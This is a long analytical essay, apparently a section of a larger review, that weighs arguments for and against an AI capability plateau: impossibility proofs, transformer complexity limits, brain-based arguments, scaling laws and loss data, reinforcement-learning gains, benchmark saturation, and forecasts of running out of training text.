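Simon does not dispute that such systems are hard to predict, but he doubts that useful approximations will always be out of reach. There is no general exact solution even for the motion of three bodies under gravity, yet NASA has flown a spacecraft into one asteroid and brought samples back from another.

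The third step is the weakest, because people often build things whose behaviour they can't predict. Saba's *AI without Fear* gives the example of a program in the language LISP that changes its own behaviour while running. No mathematical model can capture what every such program will do, but a computer can still run them. Today's language models are a more important example. Training sets their billions of weights automatically, and developers then run tests to find out what the models can do. Developers wouldn't need these tests if building a system required a model that predicted its behaviour.

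Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to the second and fourth steps. The second requires emulation, which he defines as doing a task the same way as the original, perhaps down to the same internal procedure. Most AI researchers would be content with simulation, which means getting the same results by any method that works. In the fourth, Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems fail to meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model. Rapaport replies that this shows at most that AGI is impractical with present mathematics. To show it is impossible, they would have to rule out every type of model that anyone might yet invent.

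Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car doesn't need mathematically guaranteed safety to match them. This is a little unfair, since Landgrebe and Smith define AGI partly as the ability to deal with problems about as adequately as people do. Still, they have to explain why meeting that standard requires better models of the world than people have. Simon makes a similar argument about hurricanes. Computer models of them are imperfect, but they are the best means people have of coping with them. If coping with complex systems requires accurate models, then humans can't cope either, and if it doesn't, a machine may be able to manage without them too.

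Simon then distinguishes two meanings of "emulating the brain". The first is copying a particular brain exactly enough to predict what its owner will do next. The second is building something of the same general type. Meteorologists cannot predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Complexity might well prevent the exact copying of a person, which matters to people who hope to live on as software. AGI requires only another system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human.

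It is also not clear that computers lack complexity. Simon points to the Game of Life, in which simple rules on a grid of cells produce endlessly varied patterns, and to the training of neural networks, which has several of the seven features. If software could not have these features, people could use neural organoids instead, small assemblies of living nerve cells grown in a laboratory.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that building it would take mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. The comparison is flawed because general intelligence already exists in more than eight billion human brains, whereas nobody has ever found a perpetual motion machine in nature. The analogy also doesn't apply to what they call narrow AI, which they expect to keep succeeding at tasks such as translation and image recognition.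 A terrorist group might need only a narrow system that was extremely good at designing viruses. So a technical plateau would not follow even if AGI were impossible.

### Learning human behaviour from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer something that Landgrebe and Smith do not, a formal proof. They allow that human thought is a form of computation, and that a program with human-like behaviour therefore exists. Their claim is that finding it by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and other resources.

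They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real company. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of data about human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

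Pr( A(s) is in B_s ) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from the source, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. The fraction is the chance that a random guess succeeds. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do better than that by a margin ε(n), where n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible.

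A margin is "non-negligible" if, as situations become more complicated, it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. A margin of 1/n² qualifies, and is one in 10,000 when n is 100. A margin of 1/2ⁿ is negligible because it shrinks faster than that, and at the same n it is less than one in a trillion trillion.

The proof uses a reduction, a standard technique in computer science. A reduction shows that a problem is hard by showing that any quick method for solving it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. Here, the known problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input consists of strings of n binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether some efficient program of limited length predicts every label correctly, or whether no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The input is guaranteed to fit one of these two cases.

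The two cases are very different, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing them is NP-hard. A quick method for distinguishing them would therefore give quick methods for a huge range of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues suppose that Dr Ingenia has a quick learning method. They give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if none does, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible on the usual assumption, so she cannot have such a method.

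Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem human-like in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that assembling a mind from separately learned parts cannot help, because if that could be done quickly, the whole mind could be learned quickly too.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof's error concerns where the examples come from. The problem is described as learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction needs this broader definition because Perfect-vs-Chance may involve strings and labels that have nothing to do with people. A method could therefore be excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on Perfect-vs-Chance,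 in which case there would be no contradiction.

According to Guerzhoy, the proof does establish that no quick method can learn every pattern that a quick program could produce. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. Human behaviour is much more orderly than those patterns need to be. A record of chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess.

He illustrates the gap by substituting another task. The proof does not depend on the data being about people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "sorting the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. The same reasoning would then show that machines cannot learn to sort them, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even show that machines cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is trivial.

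Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour may include unlearnable parts. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble information so thoroughly that nobody could learn them from inputs and outputs alone. But people usually need pen and paper for such work, and learning might become much easier if the data included their intermediate steps. One can also always create an unlearnable task by hiding the relevant information, such as the secret key to a code, so a successful repair would have to show that the unlearnable parts were important in their own right.

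Any future proof of a fundamental barrier would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design well suited to pictures. A method with the right bias might learn human behaviour easily even if a blind search would take for ever. Guerzhoy does not claim that such a method exists, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that AGI has not been shown to be inevitable, so the question remains open.

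I think Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem as a barrier to AGI.

Even a repaired version of the argument would still be about whether machines can resemble people, and a machine doesn't have to resemble people to be dangerous. Chess programs win while playing in ways no human would. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results also rewards success, whether or not a person would have solved the task that way.

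### What a transformer can compute

Some proofs concern the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from other positions and does a small calculation with it. One pass through all the layers produces one token. A pass can do many calculations side by side but only a limited number one after another, because the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the problem.

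The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied an idealised transformer whose numbers have limited precision. They proved that in a single pass it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve using components that count how many of their inputs are on. If a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, some quite simple tasks are outside that class.

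One such task is to follow five cups on a table through a series of swaps and report where each one ends up. A child can do it by keeping track after every swap. A transformer that has to answer in one pass can't do it if the series is long enough, because each swap depends on the result of the one before and the transformer has only a fixed number of layers to work through them.

The limit changes once the model can write down intermediate steps, as reasoning models do. It can record the positions of the cups after the first swap, read that record, work out the second swap, and carry on, with a new pass through the layers each time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows in the same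 way.

External tools extend the range further. A model can write and run a program for the cups, or store its notes in files when they no longer fit in the text it can process at once. With unlimited external memory, a suitable model could in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

People are in a similar position, and most of us need paper to do long division. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a person who responds within half a second has time for perhaps a hundred steps in sequence.

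These proofs show what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Mistakes also build up over long chains of reasoning. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 1,000 steps comes out right only about 37% of the time. Proof checkers and software tests can catch many of these errors. Unreliability may limit how useful a model is, but that is different from a proof that a task is impossible. Even if the transformer turns out to have a low ceiling, researchers could replace it with another design, as they have replaced earlier methods that stopped working.

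### The brain as proof that intelligence is possible

Human-level intelligence already exists, which is a challenge for all of these arguments. The brain is a physical object, and it arose without any designer who understood intelligence. Chalmers bases two arguments on these facts.

The first argument is about emulation, by which he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. The brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulation would behave about as intelligently as the original, so it would be human-level AI. Human-level AI will therefore exist unless something, such as a war or a ban, stops people from building it.

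Each step is open to dispute. Someone who believes in a non-physical soul that influences behaviour can deny that the brain is a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for a soul that affects the brain in ways nobody could emulate. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a perfect emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Behaviour is also the right measure for questions of survival, because a machine that acts on a plan to destroy humanity is just as dangerous if it understands nothing.

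His second argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight, by variation and selection. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because human intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Chalmers lists luck among the possible objections, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have since examined it in detail. Even if intelligence evolved on just one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone asking how it arose would live on that planet, so we can infer little from our own existence about how easily it evolves. Animals such as crows and octopuses provide some independent evidence, because they became clever on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, but they did not reach human level.

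Luck matters less to the emulation argument because engineers can study a working brain. Human-level intelligence also doesn't physically require enormous amounts of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Over thirty years, it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, around half of what an average American home uses in one year.

Estimates of the brain's computation are much less certain, because nobody knows how much of its biological detail matters. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more than 10²¹. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much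 as the brain.

Copying the brain's workings takes more computing power than matching its results. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's signalling cells would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that including their detailed electrical behaviour would need about 10²². The more detailed simulation would take ten million H100 chips. The obstacle is the cost of that hardware, which engineers would have thousands of years to reduce.

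The brain therefore shows that no law of nature forbids human-level intelligence in a physical system, but not that people can build such a system. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Similarly, the sun proves that nuclear fusion can release vast amounts of energy, but physicists have been trying to build a practical fusion power station for more than seventy years. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which Chalmers, writing in 2010, considered the main obstacle. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

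A defender of the technical plateau argument can therefore accept everything about the brain and still say that building its equal will always be too hard. But they would then be giving up the claim that there is a limit in principle, and claiming instead that no research programme will succeed over thousands of years, whether it works with software, brain scans or living nerve cells. The proofs by van Rooij and colleagues and the limits on a single pass of a transformer lend little support to that claim.

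The existence of brains does not show how far above human level machines could go. Chalmers accepts that physics must set some limit, but sees little reason to think humans are near it, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently. Evolution also worked within tight constraints that do not apply to a data centre. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a person gets from food, and its fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, millions of times slower than light.

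Humans may still be at a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because minds could vary in so many ways, and because designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a quite different design without passing through all the stages in between. Nobody has proved that he is right.

Chalmers acknowledges that emulation alone might not lead past the human level. Making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But the copy's owners could run it on faster hardware, link many copies together, or experiment on it in ways that no one could try on a living person. Even if human thought turned out to be the best kind that physics allows, machines could still do far more of it than people can.

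## Does training larger models still bring gains?

Even if no law of mathematics or physics forbids more capable machines, the method companies use to build them might stop working. That method is largely scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more compute. Most public discussion of an AI plateau is about scaling, and there are measurements to inform the debate.

### Scaling laws

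To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models, measure the loss of each on text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. One common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Here C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss at that amount of compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. A·C^(−α) is the reducible part of the loss. Researchers fit the positive constants A and α to the data. A sets the size of the reducible part, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

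If α is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the reducible part by only about 11%. To halve it, developers would have to multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05), or about a million. Halving it again would take another factor of a million. The law therefore predicts steeply diminishing returns, so a company that finds each improvement more expensive than the last has not shown that the law is failing. The law would be failing if large models did worse than predicted by the curve fitted to smaller ones.

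The value 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, several of whom then worked at OpenAI. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute, data and model size increased, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula had no floor, although they expected the curve to flatten eventually. They noticed that their fits contradicted each other at around a trillion weights, where the compute trend predicted a lower loss than the data trend allowed. They guessed that this crossing point might be near the floor, but warned that its position was very uncertain.

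Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that size and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's weights and more than four times its data, and it did better on most tests. Companies had therefore been building models that were too large for the data they used, and the first scaling laws partly reflected this correctable mistake.

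Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Its constants imply that the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.15 power of compute, so halving that part takes about 90 times the compute. The 2020 formula's figure of a million times is so much higher largely because it is for halving the whole loss.

It is less clear why larger models do better. Mircea (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, traces part of the answer to an abrupt slowdown early in training. At first a model improves on nearly everything at once. Then changes that help with some pieces of text begin to hurt with others, so their effects partly cancel. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster afterwards.

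The constants in a scaling law also depend on the training method, and a better method gives a better curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newer designs as much as using 3.7 times. If the two effects multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute. The runs were small enough that one H100 chip could in theory complete one in about three hours, and the models were scored on fairly easy tests, so the exact factors may not carry over to commercial models. But predicting a plateau by extending an old curve assumes that such improvements will stop.

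### What the floor means

E reflects the unpredictable part of a text, so it varies by type of text and tends to be lower for computer code than for conversation. Researchers can only estimate it by extending a curve well past their data. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' results and got a floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original paper.

Even if we knew E precisely, we would know little about how capable a model at the floor would be, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy to predict. Veličković (2026) warns against relying on perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to choose between models. One example in the paper is a long row of zeros that ends in a single 1. Suppose the row has 1,000 digits, and a model is certain of every zero but gives the final 1 a probability of only 1%. Its average loss is about 0.005,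 which is very low, yet it will almost always get the final digit wrong.

Something similar could happen with ordinary text. If one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument, a model that raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90% lowers its average loss by 0.0045, which would be almost invisible on a graph of loss.

The floor is not at human level either. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, pointed out that predicting a text is often harder than writing it. Scientists writing up an experiment only have to report what happened, but a model predicting their results from their description of the method has to work out how the experiment would go. A model close to the floor on scientific papers might therefore have to be better at science than the people who wrote them, though no one knows whether training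 could get that close.

Loss can also understate a model's ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, imagines a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. In the models people have built so far, lower loss has usually gone with greater ability, but that pattern may not hold for other models.

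### The dispute over a "wall"

In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, and that they measure prediction rather than understanding, which is what matters. In his view, language models learn statistical patterns in text without building a reliable model of the world, so more data makes their failures rarer but doesn't remove the cause. He recommends combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates explicit facts and rules.

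The dispute intensified in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

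OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model yet, and developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. But smaller models trained to reason step by step beat it at mathematics. Many users were disappointed again when GPT-5 arrived in August. Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using tests that people cared about in each period, and found dramatic improvement both times. Users may have missed the second improvement because OpenAI had released it gradually, through the models in between.

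Critics chose planning as their example of an ability that scaling could not provide, and researchers have tested it directly. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues gave models puzzles that required finding a series of moves to stack blocks in a given arrangement. They also disguised the puzzles by replacing the usual words with unrelated ones, so that a model could not rely on examples it remembered. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. However, it solved only about 24% of ordinary puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

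This result supports half of Marcus's claim. Scaling up pretraining had done little to improve planning by then, and the big gain came from another kind of training. But o1-preview was still a language model, so the gain did not need a fundamentally new design.

The debate then turned to longer plans. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. The models did well with few discs and failed completely with many. Marcus took this as strong evidence for his view. Critics answered that the test required the models to write out every move, and that the same models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for any number of discs. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere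 in 1,023 moves.

More recent systems have made "never" very hard to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it has to explore, work out the goal and find a way to reach it. Marcus could reply, as he began to in 2025, that systems that write and run programs already contain the symbolic ingredient he had recommended. If so, he was right about pure scaling, and companies got past the obstacle by adding that ingredient.

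Other critics call for a larger change in method. Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks, argues that predicting text will never lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn an internal model of the physical world. In a 2025 survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But LeCun does not argue that AI will plateau, and he left Meta to found a company that would build systems that learn such a model of the world.

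A limit on one method can disappear with another. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The LSTM's predictions stopped improving after about the first hundred tokens of a passage because it made poor use of anything further back, while the transformers' predictions kept improving through the whole passage. Someone who had studied only LSTMs might have correctly reported a plateau, but would have had no grounds to expect one in language models generally.

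### OpenAI's loss data

For most of this dispute, outsiders had to guess whether pretraining was still working, because companies kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which presents the log-perplexity, or average loss, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Base models have been through pretraining but not post-training.

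Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and other methods as mostly harnessing it. He describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in little space, because the higher the probability it assigns to each token in the text, the fewer bits it needs to record that token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts each figure into the probability a model typically gives the correct next token.

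| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small reductions in loss per token compound over a passage. When the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the probability a model gives to a correct 100-token passage increases by a factor of about ten billion.

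Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plotted 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but would take slightly less than one at the later rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI included on its graph.

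The reports of 2024 had a real basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI did get better predictions when it built a larger model. Loss then dropped quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, which showed that the flat stretch was not a ceiling.

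In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Its models would then have benefited almost at once from two years of accumulated research and from chips that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model of around March 2026 as the product of two years' research. If this explanation is right, the pace of improvement should soon fall back. Loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the roughly four years it took to go from GPT-3.5's level to 0.76, and the underlying trend might be close to that.

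Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation of its title, but would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates. If OpenAI used far more compute in 2026, the models may have moved further along the old curve, and the fast decline will last only as long as the company can keep multiplying its spending. If compute grew at its usual rate, OpenAI must have found a better curve.

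The measurement has several weaknesses. All 13 losses come from one dataset of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training and which, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and has pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them better at predicting code than other things. Ivanov checked for this effect in open-weight models, using web pages, code and a mixture of other text that was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's models could behave differently.

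A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may also distort the graph. OpenAI made the change with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for it. The new system tends to use fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If a piece of code takes 25 tokens under the old system and 22 under the new one, a model with a loss of 0.90 per old token would score about 1.02 per new token without being any worse. Left uncorrected, the change would hide progress around 2024 and make the earlier line too flat, exaggerating the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

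METR has since given a wider range for the acceleration, from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work. It also compares OpenAI's record with the one that Anthropic published on 4 December. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss was already falling before then, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so their loss levels are not comparable. Still, Anthropic's steady progress during OpenAI's flat years suggests that something at OpenAI caused the plateau, not a limit on pretraining.

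### Gains that loss does not capture

Anthropic's account comes from Jared Kaplan, the physicist who led the 2020 work and is now the company's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Techkoll reports that Kaplan concluded large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while leaving loss almost unchanged.

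*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts o3 slightly lower, at 147, on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155, although its base model's loss was still close to GPT-4's.

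Such gains depend partly on the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers, where it can check a result or abandon a bad approach. A loss test doesn't let the model write these steps, because it scores each prediction of the next token in a fixed text.

Reinforcement learning may have a limit of its own, since it needs some successes to reward. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems on a single attempt, but when both had hundreds of attempts, the base models solved as many or more. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so training might mostly turn rare successes into reliable ones. If so, the gains would run out once models could reliably do everything the base model could do occasionally,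 and further progress would need better pretraining. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found in the same year that longer training did produce solutions to some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. The limit may therefore depend partly on how long developers train.

Longer training brings diminishing returns as well. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". In a log-linear climb, each tenfold increase in steps adds the same amount to the score. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points take another 9,000 steps.

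Ivanov estimated how fast AI would improve if pretraining stopped getting better, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate comes from fitting the models' scores on Epoch AI's index to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

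These eighteen months came soon after companies began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, when the easiest gains were probably still available. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, the result suggests that if pretraining had stopped completely, AI progress would have slowed over that period but not plateaued.

Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits on loss, which none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic warned in reply that such limits would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train. Developers would have similar options if loss stopped falling because of a technical limit rather than an agreement.

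Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows the speedup in capabilities that one might expect if loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026. In a short research note, METR researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improving that skill can raise test scores while barely changing loss. OpenAI's earlier gains may have come mostly from this skill and its later ones more from pretraining, so total capability could have risen smoothly throughout.

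The index does show an earlier acceleration, when reasoning models appeared in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separates the trend by company and finds that the rate of improvement roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Each company may have had the same one-time benefit from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning. That reading counts against the idea that progress is speeding up without end, but it gives little support to a plateau, because each company's scores kept rising at the new, faster rate.

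### When a flat score means the test is used up

People often judge progress by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Every benchmark has a maximum, so scores flatten as models approach it, even if the models are still improving.

A simple model from the theory of testing shows how. Let θ be a system's ability and b the difficulty of a test, and suppose that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

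When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, the score is 50%. Raising ability by 2 units brings the score to 88%, another 2 units to 98%, and another 2 to 99.8%, so equal gains in ability add less and less to the score. Epoch AI's index uses a formula of this type to jointly estimate the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models, so that harder tests can measure progress once models score near 100% on easier ones.

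Mistakes in a test can lower the highest score a model can realistically get. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contained errors. A model that knew every correct answer would probably have scored only somewhat above 90%, and people could have mistaken the levelling-off of its scores for a plateau in knowledge.

Models now score at or near the maximum on many of the hardest tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skill. A better model could gain at most two points on the first and none on the second. METR has the same trouble with its own evaluations, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues indicate in the title of their 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities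 are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

A score that stayed at 40% for several years would be much better evidence of a limit, provided that developers had tried to raise it, which they may not have. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in the fourth, which it built from a programming test called WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning's focus on other kinds of work may explain the lack of acceleration.

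## Could AI run out of data to learn from?

According to scaling laws, improving a model takes more data as well as more compute, and most of the data so far has been text that people wrote. Companies have enlarged their training sets much faster than people produce new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while developers quadruple the compute they use for pretraining each year. If nothing can replace human writing as training data, pretraining will stall once developers have used all of it.

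### How much text is left?

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), most of them at Epoch AI. They first estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages train models better than collections of books and papers, and that models can go through the same text several times with little harm. Given these findings, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate in June 2024 to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and predicted that the text would run out between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

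Their estimate starts from Google's index, which holds roughly 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains about 440 trillion tokens. Their own median, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of this text was good enough to train on, then scaled the result up because developers can train on the same text more than once.

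Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, puts the supply at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and warns that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and finds that training sets are already approaching that size. The disagreement is probably about which text counts as high quality, since the 2022 forecast also assumed 10 trillion.

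If a training set has D tokens today and grows by a factor g each year, it will reach the stock S after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g) years.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives 20 trillion tokens as the top of the usual range for training sets, and Epoch AI finds that they have grown 2.7 times a year. Starting from January 2026, this gives:

| Stock of usable text | Years left | Text runs out in |
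|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 1.6 | 2027 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 | 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3.9 | 2029 |

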